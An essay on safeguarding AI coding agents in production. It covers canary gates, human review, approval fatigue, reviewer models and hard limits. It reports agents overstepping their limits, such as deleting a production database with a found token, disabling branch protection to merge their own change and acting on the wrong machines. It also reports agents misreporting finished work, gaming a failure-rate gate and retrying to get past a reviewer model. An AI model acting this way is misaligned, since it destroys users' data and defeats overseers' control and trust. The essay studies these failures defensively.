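A health gate is an automatic check that lets a release spread only while chosen measurements stay within limits. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the central service Google runs for this. After the service compares a canary with its control, the release process may continue, roll back or alert a person.

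Google recommends choosing measurements that match what users would notice. Failed requests and slow responses are good choices, but processor load is a poor one because it can rise without affecting users. Google also advises using a dozen measurements at most, though even that may be too many. If each of 12 independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a healthy release will trip at least one of them 46% of the time. Engineers who see false alarms often enough will ignore the checks or turn them off.

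For the address change, the shop might settle on this trigger before release 4 begins. The release process rolls back, without waiting for anyone's opinion, if:

- more than 0.5% of the canary's requests fail over any two minutes;
- the canary's slowest responses take twice as long as the control's;
- any new order has an old-form address that disagrees with its new columns;
- the whole shop's failure rate passes its usual ceiling, even if canary and control look alike;
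- the measurements stop arriving.

The first threshold leaves a comfortable margin. In two minutes the canary handles 1,200 requests. A healthy version would fail about one of them, and a version with a 5% failure rate would fail about 60. More than six failures would be hard to explain by chance. The fourth condition covers the case in which a bad canary damages the shared database and degrades the control too, so comparing the two shows no difference.

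A team has to write down its trigger before a release starts, because whoever is running the release can always find a reason to dismiss an alarming number. The trigger also has to name a rollback that the team has tried. Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, had neither on 1 August 2012, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against it.

Knight had installed new trading code on its eight order-routing servers over several days, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked his work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function Knight stopped using in 2003, and the missed server still contained that function. When the market opened, that server began sending orders continuously. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the opening, but the firm didn't treat such messages as alerts and nobody acted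 on them.

The staff then tried to roll back by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which reactivated the old function on those servers as well. Knight made over four million unintended trades in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

Installing code in stages does little by itself. Knight did this, but no traffic used the new function until everything went live together, so the firm learned nothing from the earlier days. The rollback returned the servers to an old version that was safe only under the previous day's settings. A team that rolls back from release 4 to release 2 avoids this problem because release 2 was running on the same database the week before.

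If release 4 passes its gates, the shop widens it to perhaps 10% of traffic, then half, then all of it. Google suggests checking first for the most obvious problems, such as crashes and failed requests, and adding subtler measurements as the release receives enough traffic to make them reliable. At least one stage should include the busiest hour of the day, because some faults appear only under heavy load.

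Before deleting the old column, the shop should wait for the longest cycle of any job that may still read it. A nightly export to the courier and a finance report that runs on the first of the month may both do so, so the wait is at least a month after release 5. The shop can then rename the column for a week. Any overlooked program that still uses `address` will fail visibly, and one command will restore the name. Finally, the agent saves a copy of the column somewhere separate and drops the original in a release that makes no other changes. The copy needs an expiry date because a forgotten file of customers' addresses is a risk.

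### Faults that pass every gate

According to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*, the navigation app Waze estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users notice. That is a lot for one technique, but preventing the other three quarters would require other safeguards.

Slow data corruption is probably the most dangerous fault that can pass the release checks. Suppose the agent's code for splitting addresses loses flat numbers. "Flat 3, 12 High Street" becomes "12 High Street", but the page loads quickly and every request succeeds. The shop hears about it a week later from customers whose parcels never came. Comparing the old and new forms of each address would catch this if whoever wrote the comparison thought of flats. The shop can restore the addresses from the old column as long as it exists, which is another reason to delay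 deleting it.

A canary can miss rare faults because it handles too few requests. If one request in 100,000 triggers a fault, a ten-minute canary handling 6,000 requests has about a 6% chance of encountering it. At full release, the fault will occur every 100 seconds on average. A canary can also miss faults in scheduled work. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one complete unit of the work it is testing, but few teams will wait that long for a monthly invoice run.

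A change to the service that controls logins, permissions or feature flags may reach every server at once instead of starting with 1%, and a mistake there can disable the tools the team would use to roll back. Engineers can sometimes release such a change by region or by customer. Otherwise they have to rely mostly on a rehearsal and a tested rollback procedure.

Rolling back a canary also can't undo effects outside the system. If the new checkout page charges each card twice, a 1% canary limits the error to 1% of customers, but rolling back doesn't refund them. Test traffic carries the same risk, and Google cautions that artificial requests sent to a billing system might cause it to charge real customers.

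Staged release has a larger gap when an agent doesn't use the release process. None of the six main incidents with coding agents, from Replit to the 48,000 files, involved a release that could have been tested with a canary, because the agents ran commands directly against databases, machines and folders. A canary would have been more useful for the Cloudflare service, where an agent added a library that crashed production. Staged release is a good defence against faulty code, but it protects a live system from an agent's direct commands only if the agent has no way to change that system outside the release process.

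### When the author reads the gauges

If the same agent writes a change, releases it, reads the measurements and decides whether to continue, any misunderstanding of the task may also shape what it checks for. An agent that never thought of flat numbers will see nothing wrong with an address that lacks one. It may also wrongly blame a jump in errors on a busy hour or a fault at another company.

There is evidence that agents overrate their own work. Tang and colleagues found many inaccurate reports by agents in session logs. Jarmak describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks, in which one model submitted finished work every time but had solved only 44% of its tasks according to an outside test. A person who has spent a month on a release can be just as partial, and people also miss things, as when staff at Knight Capital overlooked 97 emails.

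Release engineers dealt with this before agents came along by taking the decision away from the author of the change. The team sets the limits before the release starts and stores them where the agent can't edit them. A separate program reads the measurements directly from the servers and, if one breaches a limit, rolls back the release without consulting the agent. Google's central canary service works much like this. Jarmak proposes the same division for agents generally, in which an agent's own report can mark work as ready for checking, but only independent evidence can mark it as done. She also distinguishes an advisory review, after which a rejected change can still go ahead, from a gate that stops it.

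*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lets such an outside controller pause, narrow, defer or roll back an action, or pass it to a person, as well as allow or refuse it. The core of a prototype makes its decisions in a few millionths of a second, so speed is not an obstacle, but Tallam leaves testing the whole system on live agents for later.

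General measurements are the easiest to keep independent of the agent. The shop was already counting failed requests and slow pages long before the agent arrived. But someone has to write the comparison of old and new addresses specifically for this change, and if the agent writes it, the check will have the same blind spot about flats as the code. A colleague or a second model should write that check from the developer's request, without looking at the agent's code.

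An agent can also pass a gate without fixing the problem the gate is meant to detect. If told to keep the failure rate down, it might catch every error and show customers a confirmation page anyway. The measured failure rate would fall to zero even if the shop took no orders. At least one gate should therefore count completed, paid orders, which are harder to fake.

The agent should still watch the metrics, because it may notice something that no preset limit covers, such as a strange pattern in the new postcodes, and a false alarm only delays the release. A sensible arrangement lets the agent halt a release whenever it has doubts, but never lets it push one past a failed gate.

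## The case for review before consequential actions

A reviewer can catch a command that an agent sends straight to a live database, which a canary release can't. The harness can hold a risky command until a person or another model has reviewed it. With that hold in place at PocketOS, a reviewer would have seen the request to delete the storage volume before it ran.

### What a person adds

Much of what makes a change dangerous isn't written down where the agent can find it. The shop's developer may know that the courier's server reads the orders table every night, or that a colleague is halfway through correcting last week's addresses by hand. Before GPT-5.6 Sol cleaned up the wrong virtual machines, its user could have told it in one sentence which ones to clean up.

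Ghanem (2026) argues more generally, in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, that only the people a system is for can decide what it should do. Tests, code analysers and reviewing models all check a change against a stated requirement, so they can't detect a mistake in the requirement.

People also have to answer for the result, as the heads of Replit and PocketOS did. Someone who expects to explain a deployment afterwards has a reason to review it carefully first. But that person needs enough time and information to judge the deployment, or they will take the blame for something they had no control over.

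Asking also takes little time. PocketOS's outage lasted 30 hours, long enough to answer 900 questions at two minutes each. Most questions prevent nothing, so whether asking is worth the time depends on how often the agent would have been wrong. For a step that a team might take only a few times a year, such as deleting a production table, asking adds almost no time.

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor, though still rarely. The company said that "it is important for users to supervise the agent's work" when using coding agents, particularly for long runs. Nobody can read every command in a run that lasts for hours, so a team has to choose which ones to review.

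### Which actions to escalate

Escalation means stopping to put a decision to someone with the authority to make it. Ghanem uses five properties of an action to decide how much autonomy an AI system should have:

- Consequence is how severe the harm would be if the action were wrong.
- Reversibility is whether someone can undo it, and how quickly. Ghanem considers this the most important of the five.
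- Time pressure compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it.
- Verifiability is whether a check independent of the agent can tell if the action was right.
- Adversarial exposure is whether an outsider could have shaped the information behind the action, or whether the action touches the safeguards themselves.

An action needs individual approval if it could do severe harm or would be hard to undo, provided there is time for a proper review. If there isn't time, a person has to decide in advance which actions the agent may take alone, and should allow only reversible ones. Ghanem would let an agent deploy its own patch to production if the patch passes a fixed set of tests, starts with a canary release and rolls back automatically. A person should approve any deployment that lacks those protections.

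Ghanem leaves the exact thresholds to each organisation. The online shop might apply the criteria like this:

| Action | Main consideration | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Send new checkout code to a 1% canary | Rollback is automatic and the measurements are independent | The agent |
| Restart a crashed checkout server | Minutes matter and a restart does little harm | The agent, within limits agreed beforehand |
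| Drop the old address column | Only a backup can bring it back, and nothing is urgent | A person |
| Email every customer about a delay | Nobody can unsend it | A person |
| Run a "fix" that a customer pasted into a support ticket | A stranger may have written it to do damage | A person |
| Turn off a failing release check | It removes a safeguard | Whoever is responsible for the live system |

The agent also has to consider what the user has already authorized. If the user has seen the backup test and written "drop the old address column from the live database tonight", the agent doesn't need to ask again. A general request to tidy up the database doesn't give the same permission. And if the agent finds that the target differs from the one the user named, it should ask even before a routine action, because the user gave permission for a different target.

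### What to put in the request

Suppose the shop has reached the last release of its address change. The team renamed the old column `address_old` a week ago, and the agent now needs approval to delete it. A bad request might be:

> The migration is almost finished. OK to run `./migrate.sh --final` and clean up?

The developer can't tell which database the script will change or what "clean up" includes. A useful request would give the details:

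A coding agent might request review like this: "May I delete the column `address_old` from the `orders` table in `shop_live`? This is the production database; the newest order is 40 seconds old. I would run `ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN address_old;`, which would remove the old one-line address from 412,000 orders. Customers should notice nothing. In rehearsal, the table locked for under a second. At worst, an overlooked program still needs the column, or some addresses didn't split correctly and this column has the only good version. To undo the deletion, I would reload the column from this morning's separate copy, which took 25 minutes in a test on a spare server. If nobody answers, I will leave the column in place, which breaks nothing, and list this step as unfinished in the final report."

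The worst case may remind the developer of a program the agent doesn't know about. The undo plan gives a measured recovery time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, likewise suggests that tools show users whether they could recover from an action.

The last line matters because an agent may not wait. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. Astra often asked permission for certain actions, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Sometimes its reasoning showed that it knew they were automated. An agent should never treat silence as approval. If waiting would cause harm, for instance because a disk will be full by six o'clock, the request should give the deadline and a reversible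 fallback that the user has already permitted.

An agent that has mistaken its target will also describe it wrongly in the approval request. The PocketOS agent would presumably have called the volume a staging volume. The harness should therefore fill in the command and target from what is about to run, and cancel the approval if either changes.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested an approval screen built on this principle. In their main example, a user allows an agent to send only invoice totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are acceptable, so an approval prompt covering only that step looks harmless. The tested screen quotes the user's restriction and shows, in one sentence, what the earlier steps and the pending one would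 do together. Information about the earlier steps comes from a record of events that doesn't rely on the agent's account.

Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
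| Those details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The further gain from the last screen may be due to chance, since only 20 people used each screen. The requests were about email, documents and purchasing, not deployments. Reviewers with the best screen still approved about one unsafe request in four, so even a well-written request is not a reliable safeguard without a backup.

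### Approval fatigue and the 93% figure

Approval fatigue is the tendency of people who see many requests to approve them without reading them. The usual evidence is Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting a figure of 97%.

Neither number shows that users have stopped reading the prompts. If ten requests in a thousand are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of all requests and someone who always clicks yes would approve 100%, so the approval rate barely distinguishes them. A high approval rate does show that most prompts interrupt people for something they are willing to allow. Whether review works depends on the share of dangerous requests that people refuse.

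Anthropic tested how reliably people review permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue appears to be real, but it can't be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, because they missed more than four fifths of them before they had seen many prompts. They were also working on a test project where they had nothing to lose, and Anthropic was comparing them with its own product. A developer about to delete her company's database would probably check more carefully, though we can't tell from the study how much more.

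Often no one reviews what an agent does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent run everything without asking, and 31 involved uninformative prompts. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Prompting people too often may well lead them to bypass the checks.

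Asking more often can therefore make a system less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. In a rough illustration based on Anthropic's figures, if one command in 300 is dangerous and the harness asks about all 300, a tired reviewer has about a 5% chance of stopping the dangerous one. If a filter passes on only five requests, with a 90% chance that the dangerous one is among them, and the reviewer has a 17% chance of stopping it when it is, the overall chance is 0.9 × 17%, or about 15%. That is three times as high but still far too low for a production database, so the remaining requests also have to be informative.

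A team can also find out how well its own reviewers do. Ghanem recommends planting faults and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### Fewer questions, better aimed

People seem to pay more attention to plans than to single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections will be about taste rather than safety, but the high rate suggests that users read the plans. The shop's developer could approve the plan for the six-release address change once, and the agent would ask again only before deleting the column. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists the coding agent Devin among the systems that ask for approval of a plan. It also finds that most approval prompts in current products show only a raw command on a single line.

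Another method is to give the agent a written confirmation policy that says when it must stop and get the user's approval. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales software. The researchers deliberately made the tasks easy to get wrong, with vague instructions and similar-looking files, but every task could be completed safely. With the policy, the share of runs with a bad outcome fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

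Sol improved most on unauthorized transactions, which fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Its rate of destructive actions fell from 2.9% to zero. Astra took no destructive actions with or without the policy, and its overall improvement is so small that it could be noise. A written policy takes little effort to add and may help a great deal with a model that otherwise oversteps, but less with one that already behaves well. But these were office tasks, and OpenAI didn't test whether the same policy would make either model pause before a production migration.

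### A second model as reviewer

A second model can examine every command without getting tired. Claude Code's auto mode does this with a two-stage classifier. The first stage makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking. If it blocks a command, the second stage reasons about it more carefully. Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something.

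Anthropic published three error rates for the complete classifier. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In the later study with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, far more than the testers did.

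When Anthropic examined the classifier's misses, it found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission for a force push. This suggests that in production, the harness should ask the user to confirm any action that a second model classifies as irreversible and that the user hasn't named.

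A second model may also share the agent's blind spots. Ghanem expresses this with a formula from earlier research on software failures:

chance that an error gets through = (agent's error rate × reviewer's miss rate) + covariance

The covariance between the agent's failures and the reviewer's is positive if they tend to fail in the same situations. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake in 2% of tasks and the reviewer misses 6% of mistakes in general. If their failures are unrelated, 0.12% of tasks will contain a dangerous mistake that the reviewer misses. If the reviewer misses 17% of this particular agent's mistakes, the figure rises to 0.34%, almost three times as high. Ghanem recommends directly measuring the ratio of the reviewer's miss rate for a particular agent to its general miss rate, because two models from different companies may have learned from much of the same public code.

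An agent may also try to get around a refusal. In OpenAI's tests of the separate model that reviews commands in Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Claude Code limits such attempts by returning to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

### Running the command before judging it

A reviewer who sees only a command often can't know what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Caper, a system that runs each command in a sandbox before deciding whether to accept it. Caper takes a snapshot of the sandbox, runs the command with the network disconnected, and records which files change, which secrets the command reads and which connections it attempts. A second model reads a short summary of these effects alongside the user's request. If the model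 approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

The study used 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of development tasks in which carrying out a request carelessly does harm. It also used 102 purpose-built tasks in which an innocent-looking tool deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each of these 102 tasks had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

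| Reviewer | SABER: harmed | SABER: completed safely | Hidden harm: harmed | Hidden harm: completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, which have the same agent, harness and reviewing model. The reviewing model came from OpenAI, so the auto mode figures don't measure the product as Anthropic ships it.

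Compared with no review, Caper prevented harm in 13 of every 100 SABER tasks, but the agent also safely completed about nine fewer tasks per 100. Wu and colleagues report that safe outcomes held steady, but they count refusals and pauses as safe, and those rose from 9% to 19%.

In one test, the user asked the agent to run a database migration with `make migrate`, which also dropped three tables. Auto mode allowed it because the user had requested that exact command. Caper's summary showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewing model blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script. Without such summaries, the same reviewing model blocked 62% of the safe twins because it could not tell them from the dangerous versions.

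This worked because the test database was a file inside the sandbox. A production database is usually on another machine, and a trial deletion there would delete real data. With the network disconnected, the PocketOS agent's request would have shown up only as an attempted connection to Railway, without showing what the volume contained. The shop's dry run on a restored backup is closer to Caper's method. The agent can then tell the developer in its request what the command did to a copy of the real orders, instead of predicting what it would do.

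## The case for hard limits outside the model

Reviewers miss some dangerous commands, and an approved command runs with the full permissions of the agent's credentials. Some engineers would therefore reduce those permissions first. A hard limit is a restriction enforced outside the model, so it holds whatever the model does. Zed, which makes a code editor, now runs its agent's commands in a sandbox by default because the company thinks agents can't yet reliably judge what a user would want.

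Written instructions offer much weaker protection than hard limits. According to SaaStr, Lemkin gave Replit's agent eleven warnings in capital letters, but it kept changing code during the freeze. As Jarmak points out, a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of an agent's capabilities.

### One error in 10,000

Suppose an agent makes a destructive mistake in one deployment out of 10,000. The chance that it makes none in 50,000 deployments is

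(1 − 1/10,000)^50,000 ≈ e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.7%

so there is a 99.3% chance of at least one, and the average is five. A team that releases 300 changes a day will reach 50,000 in under six months. The calculation treats mistakes as independent. If they cluster because the agent keeps misunderstanding the same thing, a clean record is more likely, but a bad week is worse.

A developer would have to cut the agent's error rate to about one in a million to bring the 99% down to 5% by improving the agent alone. A limit that stops 99 out of 100 such mistakes achieves the same reduction without improving the agent.

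The improvement would also be hard to confirm. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 10,000 needs about 30,000 runs without a failure, or about three million for a rate below one in a million. A limit is much easier to check. The team can try to delete a disposable storage volume with the agent's credential, see whether the deletion fails, and repeat the test whenever someone changes the settings.

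### Where a credential works, and for what

In most of the six main incidents, the agent acted on the wrong target. A scoped credential, which works only in certain places and for certain actions, guards against this. The online shop could give its agent a credential that can change the staging database but only read the production database. If the agent mistakes production for staging, its migration fails with an error and the orders are safe.

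Restricting the types of action an agent can take prevents a different mistake. An agent may be working on the right system and still choose a drastic fix, as Amazon's Kiro reportedly did when it deleted an environment to rebuild it. A credential that lets the agent restart and update servers but not delete them prevents that kind of fix.

Separate staging and production accounts protect a team even when a permission is too broad, because a staging credential doesn't work in the production account. They also make it harder to share a resource by accident. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) describes a case from March 2026. Alexey Grigorev, founder of the teaching site DataTalks.Club, was building a new website on the infrastructure that already ran his course platform. His Claude Code agent created duplicate resources by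 mistake, tried to remove them, and deleted the production database. AWS restored the data within a day. With separate accounts, the clean-up could not have reached the course platform.

Agents often get too much power by inheriting it from their users. Tallam proposes that authority should only ever shrink as one party passes it to the next. An agent's permissions are then the overlap of everything along the chain:

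agent's authority = what the developer may do ∩ what the developer delegated ∩ what each agent in between passed on

Suppose the shop's developer is allowed to migrate both databases and delete backups. She gives an agent permission to run only the two migrations, and the agent gives a helper agent permission to run only the staging migration. The helper can't do anything else, even if something it reads persuades it to try. Each permission also expires. Under this rule, Kiro would not have gained the power to delete an environment just because its engineer had it.

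Tallam's architecture has five parts, called planes. One decides whether an action is acceptable, and the other four apply that decision to the network, the identity system, the machine and the data. If any plane that should apply the decision fails to, the action doesn't go ahead. The design "governs delegated action, not model behavior", so it doesn't depend on the model being well trained. Tallam argues for its guarantees but doesn't formally prove them.

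A team can also keep the credential away from the agent. Cloudflare adds the password to a request after the request leaves the sandbox, so the agent can use a private service without holding the password.

### Protected branches and rate limits

On a protected branch, the hosting service can reject force pushes and accept only changes that a colleague has approved. This stops an agent from erasing other people's commits, or from releasing unreviewed code by pushing to a branch that deploys automatically. Someone other than the agent has to control these rules. The agent that merged its own change by switching off the review requirement had permission to edit the branch protection, which made the protection little better than a written instruction.

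A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given time. In the unconfirmed September case, Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. A cap of 100 deletions a minute would have held it to about 170 files in that time. Rate limits help when damage accumulates item by item, as with deleted files or emails to customers. One would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database to a single request.

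### Delayed deletion and isolated backups

With delayed deletion, also called soft deletion, the service marks data as deleted but doesn't erase it until later. Until then, a mistaken deletion that would otherwise be irreversible can be undone. Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, waits 48 hours. Replit waits seven days before it permanently deletes a production database that a user has removed.

The delay only helps if somebody notices in time. When an agent deletes a live database, customers will complain within minutes. But if, on a Friday evening, an agent deletes an archive that the accountants open once a year, a 48-hour delay will run out before anyone is back at work. The delay may also cover only whole databases or volumes. Replit's documentation treats the recovery of deleted rows and tables separately, and a team needs backups for those.

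An isolated backup is one that the agent's credentials can't delete, and it is ideally kept in a different account. Jarmak warns that a recovery procedure can pass its tests and still depend on a credential that, if misused, would destroy the recovery path too. The shop should therefore restore its backups with a credential that the agent never uses.

After his accident, Grigorev put backups in more places and began testing a restore every day. He also turned on deletion protection both at AWS and in Terraform, the program his agent had used to manage the servers. This setting blocks a deletion until someone removes the protection. Chandler notes that none of these measures changed the agent itself.

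### A sandbox with the network off

OpenAI's Codex runs in a sandbox by default. In the cloud, the sandbox is a container on OpenAI's servers, in effect a separate computer. On a developer's own machine, security features of the operating system, such as Seatbelt on a Mac, enforce the sandbox. Both sandboxes block network access, and the local one also confines the agent's edits to the project folder.

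Confining an agent's edits to the project directory would have prevented most of the damage in two accidents from Adversa AI's survey, in which agents tidying up a project erased a whole drive and a home directory. Turning off network access keeps commands from reaching a live system by mistake. With it off, the Prisma command that emptied a live database in July would presumably have failed to connect.

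A sandbox usually leaves the project itself exposed. Docker's *Default security posture* explains that an agent in a Docker sandbox works directly on the user's files and can delete any of them. Uncommitted work is therefore still at risk. By default, Zed forbids writing to `.git`, the folder where Git keeps a project's history. This protects the history but also prevents the agent from committing its work, because a commit writes to the same folder.

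### The PocketOS accident, link by link

The PocketOS deletion needed several things to go wrong in a row, and a different limit could have broken the chain at each point.

| What happened | What would have stopped it | Was it available in April 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent found a token in an unrelated file | A limit on reading files outside the project, if the file was outside it | Cursor added this limit in October |
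| It sent a request to Railway | A sandbox with the network off | Cursor had one, but the published accounts don't say whether it was on |
| Railway accepted the token | A token limited to staging, with a separate volume for staging | Yes, but this token covered the whole account |
| The deletion took effect at once | A 48-hour delay | In Railway's dashboard, but not for requests from programs |
| The backups went too | Backups that the token couldn't delete | Railway had offsite copies, but customers couldn't see them |

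Any of the first four limits would probably have saved the database, and visible offsite backups would have shortened the outage. Most of these safeguards already existed in some form, which supports the view of O'Reilly, the technical publisher, that AI amplifies existing weaknesses rather than causing them. But the agent also searched for a credential and decided to delete something, which few engineers would do over a mismatch in staging.

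Crane has said that he created the token for routine work on web domains and didn't know it could delete a volume. Railway's own account partly supports this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed, but that Railway didn't make the choice clear and the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access. One customer, replying to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, wished for scoped keys, apparently unaware that Railway already offered them. A limit will protect few users if they have to find and choose it themselves.

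### What the three companies changed

In *Changelog #0288* (2026), Railway announced that it had extended its 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs. It also delayed the deletion of backups. According to Abdelwahab, the agent's request had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway promised to make the access level of each token clearer, and later in May it added point-in-time recovery for PostgreSQL databases.

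The company now encourages agents to use a connector that stores no token on the user's machine. The user picks which projects the agent can reach, and the connector offers a fixed set of tools. An agent with legitimate access to the wrong project could still harm it, so Abdelwahab's conclusion that an agent can't "go rogue" through the connector is too strong. The delay is the more reassuring change, because it works even when the agent has chosen the wrong target.

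Within days, Replit announced that it would automatically separate development and production databases, improve rollback and add a planning-only mode, Fortune reported. SaaStr admits it had never realized that the preview and the live product shared a database. The separation began as a beta feature, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

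Replit's current documentation describes a much firmer limit than the freeze. The agent can't modify the production database, and it reads live data from a read-only copy. Changes to the structure of the development database reach production only when the user publishes. Replit then flags any change that could remove data, lets the user try the app on a migrated copy of production, and waits for approval. Users can also roll back to checkpoints, which save the contents of the database as well as the code.

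**Cursor**, the tool Crane was using, has changed its defaults since April but doesn't connect the changes with PocketOS. Cursor's *Run Modes* lists them by date. In May 2026, Cursor stopped offering new users the "Ask Every Time" mode and made Auto-review the recommended default. Auto-review runs commands in a sandbox where possible and has a second model review those that need more access. In October, Cursor added an option to make the agent ask before reading files outside the project, but by default the agent can still read them freely.

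Auto-review is only partly a hard limit, since a model decides what may leave the sandbox. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* calls the feature "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". A company that wants firmer control can centrally set network rules that individual developers can't weaken.

### An agent that deploys needs the power to deploy

Starting a release requires much less power than controlling the whole production system. The shop's agent can ask the release process to deploy a new version, while the process holds the credentials and only installs code that has passed its checks. Critics of hard limits argue that the dangerous permissions always come back, because an agent can't release software if it is fully isolated. This is true when a team gives the agent a production password, but not when the agent can only request a release.

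Railway and Replit already work like this. On Railway, an administrator can mark an environment as restricted. Other team members can still deploy to it by pushing code, but they can't see its passwords, logs or settings. Replit's users publish apps the agent built, even though the agent can't write to the live database.

Emergencies are harder to handle. If the checkout page is down at three in the morning, an agent that can only ask for a release may be unable to fix it. A team can prepare a broader credential, which a person gives the agent for a specific repair and which expires within the hour. The page then stays down for some minutes longer while someone wakes up to provide it.

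### Fixed rules can't tell a good migration from a bad one

A rule can block every command that drops a column, but it can't determine whether the shop still needs the column. For example, a tool that compares a database's old and new structures may find that one column has disappeared and another has appeared, which could be a rename or a deletion. Replit asks the user which it is and warns that the data will be lost if the user doesn't confirm the rename.

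Tallam accepts a version of this criticism. Most permission systems check one request at a time, so they can't detect a series of permitted steps that adds up to something nobody authorized. The architecture tries to address this by tracking what an agent has already done in a session.

A limit can make a bad migration less harmful without detecting that it's bad. An isolated backup protects the shop whether or not the migration was sensible. But this works best for mistakes that people notice. A migration that loses customers' flat numbers would pass every one of these limits, because it runs on the right database with the right credential and deletes no tables.

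### Limits that users switch off

Users can press a company to loosen a hard limit, as OpenAI found with network access in Codex. The cloud version originally ran without network access. Users said they understood the risks and wanted to choose for themselves, partly because an agent often needs to download a missing software library mid-task. OpenAI now lets them turn on access for each project, either to listed sites or to the whole internet.

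Cursor's users have complained about its sandbox as well. One wrote on the company's forum that the sandbox never works properly and "just confuses the model". The bug report *No option to use allowlist without sandbox* says that a sandboxed command looks exactly like an ordinary one, which makes failures hard to understand. We can't tell from a few complaints how many people turn a sandbox off, but many Claude Code users already bypass permission checks, so it is reasonable to worry that people will turn off sandboxes too.

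A sandbox can also make people less impatient, because the agent interrupts them with fewer questions. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* gives this as a reason for building one, since commands without network access can run automatically. Allowing access to a short list of sites that supply software libraries removes the most common reason for switching the sandbox off, and still keeps the production database out of reach.

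How much a limit annoys people depends on how often they run into it. A developer may hit a sandbox's restrictions many times a day, but will hardly notice a 48-hour delay on deletion or a backup in another account until she needs it. Users have little reason to turn such limits off, and when the cloud provider applies them to every customer, as Railway now does with its delay, nobody has to remember to turn them on.

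## The case for training caution into the model

No hard limit stops the migration that loses customers' flat numbers, because it breaks no rule. An engineer who knew what the addresses were for would probably have checked a few of the migrated addresses before continuing. Some developers try to train the same instinct into the model.

GPT-5.6 Sol's mistake with the virtual machines shows the limits of relying on rules alone. The user had asked it to delete machines 1, 2 and 3, so a ban on deleting machines would have blocked the job. General permission to delete machines would have let Sol remove 5, 6 and 7. A credential limited to the requested machines would have worked, but somebody would have had to create it for that one request. A sensible colleague would have noticed that the names didn't match and asked the user.

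OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, calls alignment "the primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour. Alignment here means getting a model to act as its developers and users intend. OpenAI also monitors Astra's work, but treats this as an extra safeguard.

Anthropic takes a similar view in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which describes how the company wants its models to think and act. The company prefers to cultivate "values and judgment" because rules often fail to anticipate a situation, and a model trained on rigid rules may draw the wrong lesson from them. The constitution does contain a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to build biological weapons, but none covers accidentally deleting a customer's database, so Claude's caution there depends on judgment.

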